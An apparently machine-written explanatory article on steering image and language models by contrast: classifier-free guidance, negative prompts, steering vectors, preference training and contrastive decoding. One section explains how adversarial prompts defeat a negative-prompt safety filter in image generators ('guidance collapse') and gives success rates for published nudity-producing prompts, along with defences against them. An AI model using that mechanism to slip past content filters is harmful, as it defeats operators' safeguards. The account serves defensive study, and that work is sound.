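# Steering AI models toward and away from described concepts

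## What it means to steer a model by contrast

Steering by contrast means changing what an AI model produces by specifying something to move toward and something to move away from. Someone using an image generator can type "a quiet street at dawn" as the prompt and "cars, people" in a separate box for things to avoid. A company training a chatbot can collect pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, and adjust the model so that the better kind becomes relatively more likely. A researcher can run a language model on honest text and on deceptive text, record how its internal state differs between the two, and add that difference to its internal state while it writes. These techniques developed separately and use different terms, but each uses the difference between a wanted condition and an unwanted one to push the model toward the wanted one. Several of them matter to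 alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

### How the models produce text and pictures

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

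A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Each layer modifies the activations from the layer below and passes them on, and the network computes the logits from the last layer's activations. Anyone with access to the network can change the activations at a middle layer, and the layers above then compute from the changed numbers.

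The most common kind of image generator, a diffusion model, works by removing noise in steps. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), generation begins with pure random noise. At every step, the network estimates which part of the current picture is noise, and the program uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner picture for the next step. The network can also take a description of the desired image as an extra input, so its estimate for the same noisy picture is different with the description "malamute" than with no description.

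Preference pairs are used to train models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a model produces two answers to one prompt and a human labeller marks the better one as the chosen response and the other as the rejected response. Training on many such pairs changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how every layer computes.

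### The general recipe

One line of arithmetic covers most of what follows:

new output = anchor + strength × (toward − away)

The toward term is the model's output under the wanted condition, and the away term is its output under the unwanted condition. The contrast is the toward term minus the away term. The program adds the contrast to an output called the anchor, and a number called the strength sets how much of the contrast to add. At strength 0, the anchor is unchanged. It is also unchanged, at any strength, wherever the toward and away terms are equal.

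Image generators use this formula almost unchanged, where it is called classifier-free guidance. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses the prediction for an empty caption as both the anchor and the away term. A strength of 1 then gives exactly the toward term, and any higher strength overshoots it. Overshooting is usually deliberate. According to *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026), it can bring the picture closer to the description, but it reduces variety among pictures.

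For language models the recipe has a second reading in terms of probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three models: a base model as the anchor, an "expert" that imitates desirable text as the toward term, and an "anti-expert" that imitates undesirable text as the away term. For each possible next word they took the base model's logit and added strength × (expert logit − anti-expert logit). Softmax puts logits into an exponent, and there sums become products, differences become ratios and multipliers become powers. So, up to a final rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one:

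new probability ∝ base probability × (toward probability ÷ away probability)^strength

A word that is twice as likely under the toward condition as under the away condition has its base probability doubled at strength 1 and multiplied by eight at strength 3. (In image generation the same reading holds only approximately. Ho and Salimans point out that the estimates of an unconstrained network need not correspond to any consistent set of probabilities.)

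### A worked example: kind, cruel and zebra

Suppose a language model has reached the words "The landlord was" and only three continuations are possible. The toward condition is an instruction to describe kind people, and the away condition is an instruction to describe cruel ones. The starting probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Base | Toward | Away | Toward ÷ away | Result at strength 1 | Result at strength 3 |
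|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| cruel | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.799 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| zebra | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

At strength 1 the recipe works well. "Kind" gets 0.50 × 3.5 = 1.75, "cruel" gets 0.49 × 0.36 = 0.18 and "zebra" gets 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. Dividing each by their total gives 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05.

At strength 3 the ratios are cubed, so 3.5 for "kind" becomes about 43, and 10 for "zebra" becomes 1,000. The probability of "cruel" falls almost to zero, as intended, but "kind" drops back to 68%, and "zebra", which is irrelevant, rises from 1% to 32%. At strength 5, "zebra" would reach 79%.

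The toward condition doesn't favour zebra, whose probability there is 0.01, the same as in the base model. Contrast raises zebra only because the away condition puts so much probability on cruel that zebra is left with 0.001. The ratio of 0.01 to 0.001 is 10, which is larger than the ratio of 0.70 to 0.20, which is 3.5, because a ratio doesn't depend on how small the two probabilities are.

Liu and colleagues explain their method by saying that a word ends up likely only if the base model and the expert both give it a high probability and the anti-expert does not. This is a fair description at low strength but fails at high strength, as zebra shows. They also adopted a safeguard that happens to prevent this failure. Before applying the contrast, they discard every word outside the base model's most probable candidates, for instance the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Here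 kind and cruel already make up 0.99, so zebra is discarded before the multiplication, and strength 3 gives kind 99.9%. The safeguard needs a list of candidate words to prune, so it works with logits but not with a raw activation.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a theorem about how word probabilities change as steering strength grows in a simplified language model. Most words' probabilities rise, peak and then fall, but the words with the largest toward-to-away ratio keep gaining until they have all the probability, and those with the smallest keep losing. The example follows the same pattern: "kind" peaks at about 0.89 near strength 1.4, while "zebra" keeps rising. The theorem assumes that each word belongs to exactly one concept and is more likely in contexts that share it, so the words that keep gaining always belong to the wanted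 concept. When this assumption fails, a word outside that concept, such as "zebra", can keep gaining instead.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven real language models by adding a vector to their activations, and found the same rise and fall. The words that dominated at extreme strength were mostly on topic, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. For some concepts and layers, however, a punctuation mark dominated over a range of strengths and the text degenerated.

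A contrast amplifies every difference between its two conditions, including unintended ones. Liu and colleagues trained their anti-expert on toxic internet comments, so they trained the expert on non-toxic comments from the same source so that the features shared by both sets would largely cancel. Across 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to about 13%, while perplexity (lower means more fluent) worsened from 25 to 32. When they dropped the expert and used the base model as the toward term, the toxic share was 19% and perplexity was 52. They suspect that the base model and the anti-expert made a poorer contrast. The usual advice is therefore to build contrast pairs, which are two inputs or texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest.

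### Concepts as directions

Applying the recipe to activations requires an interpretation of the numbers in them. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and the difference between two activations is an arrow in that space. A concept direction is an arrow along which a concept grows stronger or, going backwards, weaker. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives furriness as an example. If an activation lies far along the furriness direction, the network is representing its input at that layer as strongly involving fur. Each activation lies along thousands of such directions at once, to varying degrees. The activations for pictures or sentences about different cats are close together because they lie far along many of the same directions.

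The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent the features of their inputs in this way, as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues. An older finding gives the flavour. In some language models of the early 2010s, the lists of numbers that stood for words obeyed a rough arithmetic in which king minus queen came out close to man minus woman. Rearranged, this reads

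queen ≈ king + (woman − man)

and that is the general recipe again, with king as the anchor, woman as the toward term, man as the away term and a strength of 1.

A strong version of the hypothesis holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, while a weak version holds that only some are. Steering toward kindness requires only that kindness be one of those directions in that model and at that layer. Lee and colleagues also distinguish two possible uses of a direction, measuring how much of a concept is present and changing how much is present, and steering depends on the second. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that suits steering well, in which a direction represents an attribute if moving the activation along it makes the attribute more probable.

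If a concept has a direction, contrast is a natural way to look for it. For example, a sentence about a kind landlord can be paired with one about a cruel landlord that has the same grammar, topic and length. Subtracting the model's activations for one sentence from its activations for the other removes much of what they share, and averaging the results over many pairs reduces incidental differences. The average is a steering vector, which a program can add to the model's activations or subtract from them.

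### Why alignment researchers like it

A training algorithm could maximize a score instead of learning from contrasts, but for most things people care about, nobody can write a function that scores how good a piece of behaviour is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg: a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. People can still recognize a well-scrambled egg, so Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. An answer took three to five seconds on average. It is unclear how anyone would write a scoring function for a backflip by hand, but a simulated robot learned to do one from about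 an hour of this feedback.

Relative judgments of two answers are also often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov and colleagues note. They add that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. The task in training is to select from what the model can already do, and a pair of examples may be enough for that. Another advantage of preference training, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that it shows the model which responses to avoid, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only supplies text to imitate.

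Steering by contrast can work with little data. Liu and colleagues substantially cut toxicity with an expert and an anti-expert trained on data sets of about 650 comments. Steering vectors require no retraining. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes building them from pairs as simple as one multiple-choice question written twice, once ending with the letter of the wanted answer and once with the letter of the unwanted answer.

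A comparison shows which of two answers is preferred, but not how good either one is. In the standard statistical model of preferences, which Rafailov and colleagues use, adding the same amount to both answers' scores doesn't change the predicted preference. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of dreadful ones can therefore carry the same label, and a model may learn the same thing from both. Because contrast doesn't require people to define a good answer, it also can't establish on its own whether a model's answers are good enough.

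### Where the contrast goes in

Image generators apply the contrast to the denoising prediction at each step. The away term comes from a negative prompt, a text describing what the picture should not contain. Methods that work on logits, the network's final scores for each possible next token, apply the contrast once per token. They need only these scores, so one model can steer another. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 this way, although they could see only its 100 most likely tokens at each step. Their toward and away terms came from separate models, but one model can provide both if it is given two opposed descriptions.

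Activation methods intervene earlier in the model, at a chosen layer. They usually compute the contrast once, from examples, and reuse the same vector on every new prompt, so the vector doesn't depend on the current text's content, whereas a contrast of logits is recomputed for each token.

Preference training stores the contrast in the model's weights. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) adjust the model to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, so the trained model can write without a second condition or a subtraction step. Changing weights is still closely related to changing activations, because a changed weight affects the output by changing the activations that come after it. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write steering vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning as one formula with an adjustable strength. In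 tests on two mid-sized language models, increasing the strength of any of the three at first produced more of the wanted concept, but eventually made the text less coherent and less relevant.

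## Negative prompts in image generators

Image generators take a negative prompt in a separate box because they handle negation badly in an ordinary prompt. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of asking Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of diffusion models, for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", which will almost certainly produce a man with one. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, add that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses sometimes produces glasses more often than just asking for a scientist. The part of the system that reads the prompt is weak at negation, so naming a thing tends to make it appear. Moving the word to the negative prompt works much better but still fails often, and most of the failures come from the formula used to apply it.

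### Deriving classifier-free guidance

Negative prompts are a modification of classifier-free guidance. The method it replaced, by Dhariwal and Nichol, used two networks. One was a diffusion model, which produces a picture x with probability p(x) when it has no description to follow. The other was a classifier, which estimates p(c|x), the probability that picture x fits description c. Dhariwal and Nichol wanted to draw pictures in proportion to

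p(x) × p(c|x)^γ

where γ is the strength. At γ = 1 this gives pictures that fit the description, in their natural proportions. A higher γ favours the pictures that fit it most unmistakably.

A diffusion model never computes p(x) itself. Its noise estimate is equivalent, up to sign and scale, to the slope of log p(x), which is the direction in which to alter the pixels to make the picture more probable. Taking logs turns the product into a sum and the exponent into a multiplier:

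slope of log target = slope of log p(x) + γ × slope of log p(c|x)

The last term was the expensive one. During most of the process the picture is largely noise, and classifiers trained on clean photographs are useless on it, so this method needs a special classifier trained on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier with Bayes' rule, p(c|x) = p(x|c) × p(c) ÷ p(x). Since p(c) is the same for every picture, it has no slope, which leaves

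slope of log p(c|x) = slope of log p(x|c) − slope of log p(x)

One diffusion model can supply both terms on the right, as long as its training sometimes blanked out the captions. Running it with the description gives the first term, and running it with an empty prompt gives the second. Substituting them and going back to noise predictions gives

guided prediction = neutral + γ × (described − neutral)

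where "neutral" is the prediction for the empty prompt. The price is two runs of the network per step instead of one.

### Replacing the empty prompt

To get a negative prompt, one puts the unwanted description where the empty prompt used to be. (By Guo and Du's account, the community of users found this out after the original method had appeared.) Nobody has to retrain anything. The formula becomes

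guided prediction = negative + strength × (prompt − negative)

where "prompt" and "negative" are the network's predictions for the two texts. The same thing with the terms collected is strength × prompt − (strength − 1) × negative. At a strength of 7.5, the program adds 7.5 times the prompt's prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the negative one. At a strength of 1 the negative prompt has no effect at all.

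The empty prompt served as both the away term and the anchor in the original formula, and the unwanted description now replaces it in both roles. The replacement is meant to supply a new away term, but it has an odd side effect on the anchor, because the calculation now starts from the prediction for what the user wants to avoid and depends on the contrast to move away from it. This rarely matters for everyday requests, since the contrast is large.

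### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked negative prompts as Stable Diffusion 2 generated individual pictures in 30 denoising steps. They recorded the model's cross-attention, which scores how strongly each patch of the picture matches each word of a prompt. For a picture of a woman, the word "glasses" matched the area of her face within the first four steps when it was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

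The delay occurs because the network processes the two prompts separately on the same noisy picture and combines their results only in the final subtraction. The run for the negative prompt has no access to the words "a woman", so it can find the right place for glasses only once a face has begun to show in the picture. Ban and colleagues compared the strength of the negative word's attention with that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, using ten pairs of prompts with ten random starts each. The ratio peaked at about step 5 for nouns and levelled off near step 10 for adjectives such as "rusty", because the object being described, such as a coin, has to appear first.

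In the middle steps, the negative prompt removes an object because the two predictions contain similar patterns in the same place, and subtracting one from the other cancels the pattern. Ban and colleagues support this with cases where removal failed. In one successful picture, attention to an unwanted potted plant reached the right spot between steps 4 and 7. In an unsuccessful one, it got there only at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete and the subtraction altered only small details.

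Using a negative prompt only in the early steps of generation can add the very object it was meant to exclude, an effect Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. They found prompts that produced pictures without glasses. When they used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, the finished pictures contained glasses.

They argue that subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from a plain area leaves the same outline that adding it would. Faint outlines are rare in real photographs, which show either a pair of glasses or a plain background, so the network's prediction for the ordinary prompt now tends toward completing the glasses. The negative prompt counteracts this tendency while it stays on, but if the program drops it after three steps, the tendency continues unopposed.

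To test the first half of this account, Ban and colleagues ran five pairs of prompts with ten random starts each, and found that adding the negative prompt did shift the ordinary prompt's prediction toward the unwanted object. As evidence for the second half, they point out that predictions at consecutive steps have a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% (100% would mean the same direction). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the picture barely changes between consecutive steps, so the predictions would be similar in any case.

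Subtracting a negative prompt too early does harm and subtracting it too late has no effect, so Ban and colleagues tried a window in the middle. A negative prompt that started at step 1 needed about ten steps to remove an object, one that started at step 6 needed about four, and one that started after step 11 didn't work. They settled on steps 5 to 15 and tested this window on six data sets, with 1,000 prompts from each and five random starts per prompt, using the model GPT-4V as the judge.

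Using the negative prompt only during the window preserved more of the original picture but removed the object less often. GPT-4V judged the object removed in about 54% of cases with the window and about 63% with the negative prompt on throughout. (The caption of the results table swaps these two columns, but the table also gives the window's success rate as 85% of the ordinary method's, which matches 54 divided by 63.) GPT-4V found the window's picture closer to the original in 83% of comparisons. Human judges counted more removals, 65% with the window and 80% without it, and agreed that the window changed the picture less.

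Timing also matters when the aim is novelty. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 for things like "a new type of pet". At each step, a second model that can describe pictures identified the animal in the half-finished image, and the program added that animal's name to the negative prompt. This produced odd but believable creatures. Applying the full list of names from the first step made the pictures less creative.

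### Why negation distorts the picture

Timing aside, the sums behind negation are badly behaved. Theorists usually study the simplest version, which takes the guidance formula and flips its sign:

guided prediction = neutral − γ × (negative − neutral)

Running the derivation backwards shows which pictures this aims for. It draws them in proportion to

p(x) ÷ p(c|x)^γ

where c is now the unwanted description. That looks reasonable, since a picture that probably fits c gets divided by a larger number. The trouble is at the other end. A probability can't exceed 1, so multiplying by p(c|x), as ordinary guidance does, can only take weight away from a picture. Dividing by it can add weight without limit. A picture that the model would almost never produce can come to dominate if it is also extremely unlikely to fit c.

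Suppose someone asks an image generator for an English breakfast with "egg" in the negative prompt, and the generator can produce only three kinds of picture. The first two columns of numbers are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Kind of picture | Share before negation | Probability that it fits "egg" | Share after dividing, γ = 1 | Share after dividing, γ = 2 | Share using 1 − p |
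|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast without an egg | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.988 |
| Breakfast with an egg | 0.499 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.010 |
| Meaningless smear | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

The negative prompt removes the egg as intended. But it also penalizes an eggless breakfast, which still resembles things that come with eggs, more than a smear, which resembles nothing. As a result, at γ = 2 the generator produces smears 95% of the time. The same fault made "zebra" rise in the example of the kind and cruel landlords. The safeguard used there isn't available for an image generator, which has no list of candidate pictures to prune.

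Koulischer and colleagues point out that the target may not be a proper probability distribution. If p(c|x) is zero over a whole region, dividing by it gives infinity there, and no rescaling will make the total equal one. They also describe this fault in terms of forces. The pull toward a description is roughly like a spring, stronger the further the picture is from fitting it. Flipping the sign gives a push that is strongest far from the unwanted concept, where no push is needed, and weakest right next to it.

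In a one-dimensional example with a few separate clusters of data, they used this push to avoid one cluster and got a distribution that looked nothing like the remaining ones. They caution that real pictures have vastly more dimensions and much less tidy clusters, and that negative prompts are plainly useful in practice. Still, other researchers have since confirmed on real generators the prediction that negation will push pictures too far.

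### Making the push depend on the picture

The repair that Koulischer and colleagues propose, dynamic negative guidance, starts from a better target. If p(c|x) is the probability that a picture fits the unwanted description, then 1 − p(c|x) is the probability that it doesn't, and one can aim for

p(x) × (1 − p(c|x))

This multiplies by a number no greater than 1, so it can't make any value larger. The resulting mix, shown in the last column of the table, is 98.8% eggless breakfasts, 1% breakfasts with eggs, and hardly any smears.

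Taking the slope of the log of this target gives the old push away from c, multiplied by p ÷ (1 − p), where p means p(c|x). When p is 0.01, this factor is about 0.01, and the push practically disappears. The factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.99. The push is now strong near the unwanted concept and weak elsewhere, as it should be.

A classifier could supply p, but classifier-free guidance was introduced to avoid needing one. Koulischer and colleagues instead estimate p as the picture develops. At each step they check whether the new noisy picture is closer to the model's prediction under the unwanted description or to its prediction without a description, and they raise or lower p accordingly. The estimate needs a starting guess and two further settings that they tune by hand.

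On two small benchmarks, handwritten digits and tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, dynamic guidance removed one class at a time and kept the other classes intact better than ordinary negation did. In Stable Diffusion 2, with an English breakfast as the prompt, both methods could remove the egg. When the negative prompt was an irrelevant "view of a skyline", dynamic guidance switched off, while ordinary negation still altered the picture, including a teacup. This second test used five prompts, with settings tuned for each. It measured how much the pictures changed but didn't use an object detector to confirm that the unwanted object was gone, so the result is suggestive at most.

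In *ContrastiveCFG*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the 1 − p target. It works well only if p is close to 1 for every picture that fits the unwanted description, which requires concepts that exclude each other. Digits meet this requirement, but most text descriptions overlap with many others. In the paper's toy example, the task is to avoid red in data that form three clusters, two entirely blue and one a mixture of blue and red. Ordinary negation drove samples out of all three clusters. Dynamic guidance left the blue clusters alone but kept producing samples from the mixed one. If half the data at some point are red, 1 − p is one half there, so the target only halves the number of samples. In one of the paper's test pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, dynamic guidance was too weak to remove a cane.

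Their own method does without p. It looks only at d, the distance between the neutral prediction and the prediction under the unwanted description. If the two are close, the picture already looks like the unwanted concept, because adding the description changes nothing. They then multiply the ordinary push by

2e^(−τd²) ÷ (1 + e^(−τd²))

where τ is a setting that controls how quickly the push fades. They derive this factor from a contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards a system for telling two sources of data apart. The ordinary push grows in proportion to d. With τ = 1 and a strength of 1, the new push is 0.54 at a distance of 1, falls to 0.07 at a distance of 2, and is below 0.001 at a distance of 3.

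Chang and colleagues tested negative prompts on 100 pairs of lookalike categories, such as malamute and Siberian husky, with 100 pictures per pair. The generator had to produce one member of the pair while avoiding the other. Ordinary negation avoided the unwanted category in 99.96% of pictures but produced the wanted one in only 49.6%. In the rest, it had pushed the picture so far from the unwanted category that it no longer showed the wanted one either. Dynamic guidance produced the wanted category in 83.1% of pictures and ContrastiveCFG in 91.0%, and both still avoided the unwanted one in about 99%.

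The advantage is smaller for free-form text. Chang and colleagues built a benchmark of negative prompts that overlap with the ordinary prompt without contradicting it, and had a vision-language model judge whether each picture satisfied both. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of pictures that did rose from 73.0% with ordinary negation to 77.8% with their method. On the larger SDXL, it rose from 79.3% to 81.2%, and an older method, Safe Latent Diffusion, did equally well at 81.3%. Their method's push behaves sensibly, but Chang and colleagues concede that there is no formula for the distribution it samples from, whereas dynamic guidance has a stated target distribution.

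### When the contrast vanishes

A company running an image generator might use a fixed negative prompt as a safety filter against users who are trying to get around it. In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) show that the standard formula has a weakness, which they call guidance collapse, when it is used this way.

Imagine that a single number measures how much of the unwanted concept a prediction contains. The neutral prediction is 0 and the negative prompt's prediction is 1. An attacker finds a prompt whose prediction is 0.95, and the strength is 7.5. The standard rule gives

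1 + 7.5 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.625

which is closer to the unwanted concept than to neutral. If the attacker gets to 0.99, the result is 0.925, and at 1 the contrast is zero and the generator simply follows the negative prompt. The text that the company wrote to describe forbidden pictures has become the instruction for making one.

A harmless prompt at 0.1, however, comes out at −5.75, a large push for a picture that needed almost none. Jain and colleagues prove that, in general, the distance between the guided prediction and the negative one equals the strength multiplied by the gap between the prompt's prediction and the negative one. As with the inverted density, the push is therefore weakest when the prompt's prediction is closest to the negative one, which is when it is most needed.

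The simplest fix is to change the anchor. The contrast stays the same, but the program adds it to the neutral prediction:

0 + 7.5 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.375

Now the result lies on the far side of neutral, and if the contrast vanishes, the generator falls back to what it would draw with no description. The formula itself isn't new. Jain and colleagues note that earlier work used it to combine several descriptions in one picture, and what they add is the reason to prefer it as a defence. (A neutral prediction isn't guaranteed to be harmless, of course. It reflects whatever was in the training data. But it doesn't depend on anything the attacker typed.)

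This account holds only if adversarial prompts produce small gaps in practice, and Jain and colleagues checked that they do. Such prompts typically avoid naming the forbidden concept, and many look like strings of unrelated words. The probability that the gap was below a threshold of 1.0 was 39% for adversarial prompts and 10% for ordinary ones.

They then tested the fix on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 95 published adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity. Without a defence, 93.7% of the prompts succeeded. The standard negative prompt reduced this to 34.7%, and moving the anchor to the neutral prediction reduced it to 11.6%.

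A further step brought it to 2.1%. When the two predictions are already close, the program adjusts the noisy picture to bring them closer still. The aim is to eliminate the difference between them, which is safe with a neutral anchor because the generator then falls back to neutral. The adjustment fades smoothly as the gap widens, so ordinary prompts are mostly unaffected.

The complete method did less well on some other tests. It let through 16.6% of a second collection of 1,000 adversarial prompts, compared with 44.4% for the standard negative prompt. For violent images, which are harder to define and detect, success fell from 94.8% to 50.0%. AdvUnlearn, a defence that retrains the model, let nothing through on either set of nudity prompts, although its pictures matched ordinary prompts slightly less well. All these prompts came from collections that other researchers had already released,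 so the results measure resistance to known attacks, and an attacker who studied the new rule might do better.

The complete method is also slow. It takes 14.29 seconds per picture instead of 5.45, mostly because of the extra adjustment; moving the anchor alone takes 6.80. The complete method also makes other objects harder to recognize. When Jain and colleagues used it to suppress one of ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the suppressed object in only 0.06% of pictures, but its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%. Moving the anchor adds little time and looks worth doing wherever a negative prompt serves as a filter. Whether the extra adjustment is worth adding depends on how much delay and damage to other objects the operator will accept.

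### Generators that take only a few steps

Many newer image generators work in one to eight steps. Developers make them by distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce in a few steps what a slower one does in many. These models normally run without guidance, and adding it degrades their output. Guo and Du used one to generate a Canadian winter landscape in four steps, with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake still appeared, and the trees were oversaturated. With very few steps, the output may blend both prompts, so that the negative prompt adds what it names.

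Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain why negative prompts work poorly in few-step generators. In a generator with many steps, each prediction slightly corrects a picture that both prompts share, so the two predictions differ only slightly, mostly in the unwanted concept. In a few-step generator, a single step goes most of the way to a finished picture, so the two prompts lead to quite different pictures, and subtracting one from the other gives a muddled image. The findings of Ban and colleagues suggest a second reason. A negative prompt needs several steps to locate its object, and a four-step generator finishes before then.

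Chen and colleagues therefore apply the contrast earlier, inside the network's attention layers. At each layer they compute the attention output for the ordinary prompt and for the negative prompt, and extrapolate:

new output = ordinary + strength × (ordinary − negative)

The method starts from the ordinary prompt's output, so if the contrast with the negative prompt vanishes, the ordinary prompt still determines the result. If the new output is too large compared with the ordinary one, the method shrinks it to a fixed limit without changing its direction. It then blends the result with the ordinary output, which brings it closer to the values that later layers usually receive. An earlier method that subtracted inside the attention layers without these safeguards produced broken images on some of the same generators.

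Their method improved an automatic score of human preference on all seven generators they tested without ordinary guidance. These generators used between 1 and 25 steps. On the four-step Flux-Schnell, for example, the score rose from 1.029 to 1.099. But all these measurements used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they show that the method improves image quality but are much weaker evidence about whether it can remove a specific object, such as a lake.

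Guo and Du aim to remove unwanted concepts by changing the attention layers. An attention layer compares each patch of the picture with every word of the prompt, then adds to the patch a weighted mixture of the words' values, the numbers that carry their content. Guo and Du append the words of the negative prompt to the prompt and flip the sign of their values. If the negative prompt is "lake", the layer subtracts a large amount of that word's value from a patch that strongly matches it, and almost none from a patch of forest. They compare this to noise-cancelling headphones. The method needs no separate estimate of how much of the concept is present, since the attention scores already measure it for each patch, layer and step. Like dynamic guidance and ContrastiveCFG, the method pushes hardest where the unwanted concept is strongest.

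Guo and Du tested their method on 200 deliberately difficult pairs, such as a bicycle without wheels. It scored 0.420 for leaving out the unwanted item in a version tuned for image quality, and 0.545 in a stronger version. Earlier methods for few-step generators scored 0.320 to 0.380, and ordinary guidance in generators with many steps scored 0.300. The new method therefore works fairly well in few-step generators by the standards of the field, but those standards are low, since every method often fails when the negative prompt names an essential part of the object. When Guo and Du put the main object itself, a car, in the negative prompt, the car was half cancelled and came out as a kind of abstract art.

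### What guidance samples from

According to the derivation of classifier-free guidance, a generator produces pictures in proportion to p(x) × p(c|x)^γ, and the criticism of negation relied on the corresponding formula with division. Generators don't exactly follow either formula. The algebra is correct at each noise level separately, but generation passes through all the levels in turn, and following the right slope at each one doesn't guarantee the right distribution at the end. Bradley and Nakkiran had already shown that two standard sampling procedures don't produce the distribution in the first formula.

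Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, worked out exactly what comes out instead, for samplers that add no fresh randomness along the way. The result is the promised distribution multiplied by a correction:

actual ∝ p(x) × p(c|x)^γ × e^(−penalty)

The penalty for a picture is ½γ(γ − 1) times the squared disagreement between the toward and away predictions, summed along the path that leads to the picture. Each moment in the sum is weighted by how fast the noise is changing. At γ = 1 the penalty is zero, and the generator samples from the plain conditional distribution. Above 1, pictures become rarer if the two predictions disagree strongly along their paths. In a toy model with known slopes, the samples closely matched this formula.

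Their theorem allows any reference distribution as the away term, provided that the promised distribution can be made to add up to one, so it also covers many cases of negative prompting. In those cases, the inverted density gives more weight to pictures far from the unwanted concept, where the two predictions tend to disagree most. The penalty would then work against the distortion. This may be part of the reason why negative prompts behave better in practice than the simple formula suggests, although this explanation is inferred from the theorem and has not been measured.

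Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, completely solved a simpler case in which the pictures fitting a description form several clusters and the neutral prediction represents them all as one broad blob. In this case, guidance exaggerates whatever sets each cluster apart from the average, in proportion to the guidance strength. It also concentrates the results around a single picture, the one the generator would make if it started from zeros instead of random noise. This concentration has a limit, which they calculated, so variety shrinks but does not disappear. They found both effects in large image generators, and together these explain the common complaint that strongly guided pictures look exaggerated and too much alike.

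The assumption about the blob differs from the textbook account, in which the neutral model covers everything and the description picks out a part. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that their assumption is more realistic, because images generated without a description are visibly worse. If they are right, some of the benefit of guidance comes from moving away from a cruder model of the same thing, rather than from the description. Their analysis also includes autoguidance, a variant in which the away term uses the same description as the toward term but comes from a weaker version of the generator.

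## Contrastive decoding with a strong and a weak model

Autoguidance has an older counterpart in language models, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). A language model that always picks its most probable next token soon repeats itself. In their tests with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 71% of four-token sequences were repeats. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities avoids the repetition, but a few unlucky draws can send the text off topic. Both faults are worse in small models, so contrastive decoding runs a small model alongside the large one and chooses tokens to which the large model assigns a much higher probability than the small one does.

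### The scoring rule

To choose each token, the program goes through four steps:

1. The strong model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The program discards every token whose probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
3. The weak model computes its own probabilities, and each surviving token gets the score log(strong probability) − log(weak probability).
4. The program extends the text with the highest-scoring tokens. It keeps the five best partial texts as it goes, in case the second-best choice now turns out better later.

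A typical pair is a 13-billion-parameter model and a 125-million-parameter model from the same family. Neither needs any extra training.

In one of the paper's examples, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the strong model tends to repeat them. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The weak model also favors the place names but gives "1961" a far lower probability, so the subtraction ranks "1961" first.

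The strong model supplies the toward term and the weak model supplies the away term. The score contains only this contrast and has no anchor, so only step 2 keeps the output close to what the strong model would ordinarily write.

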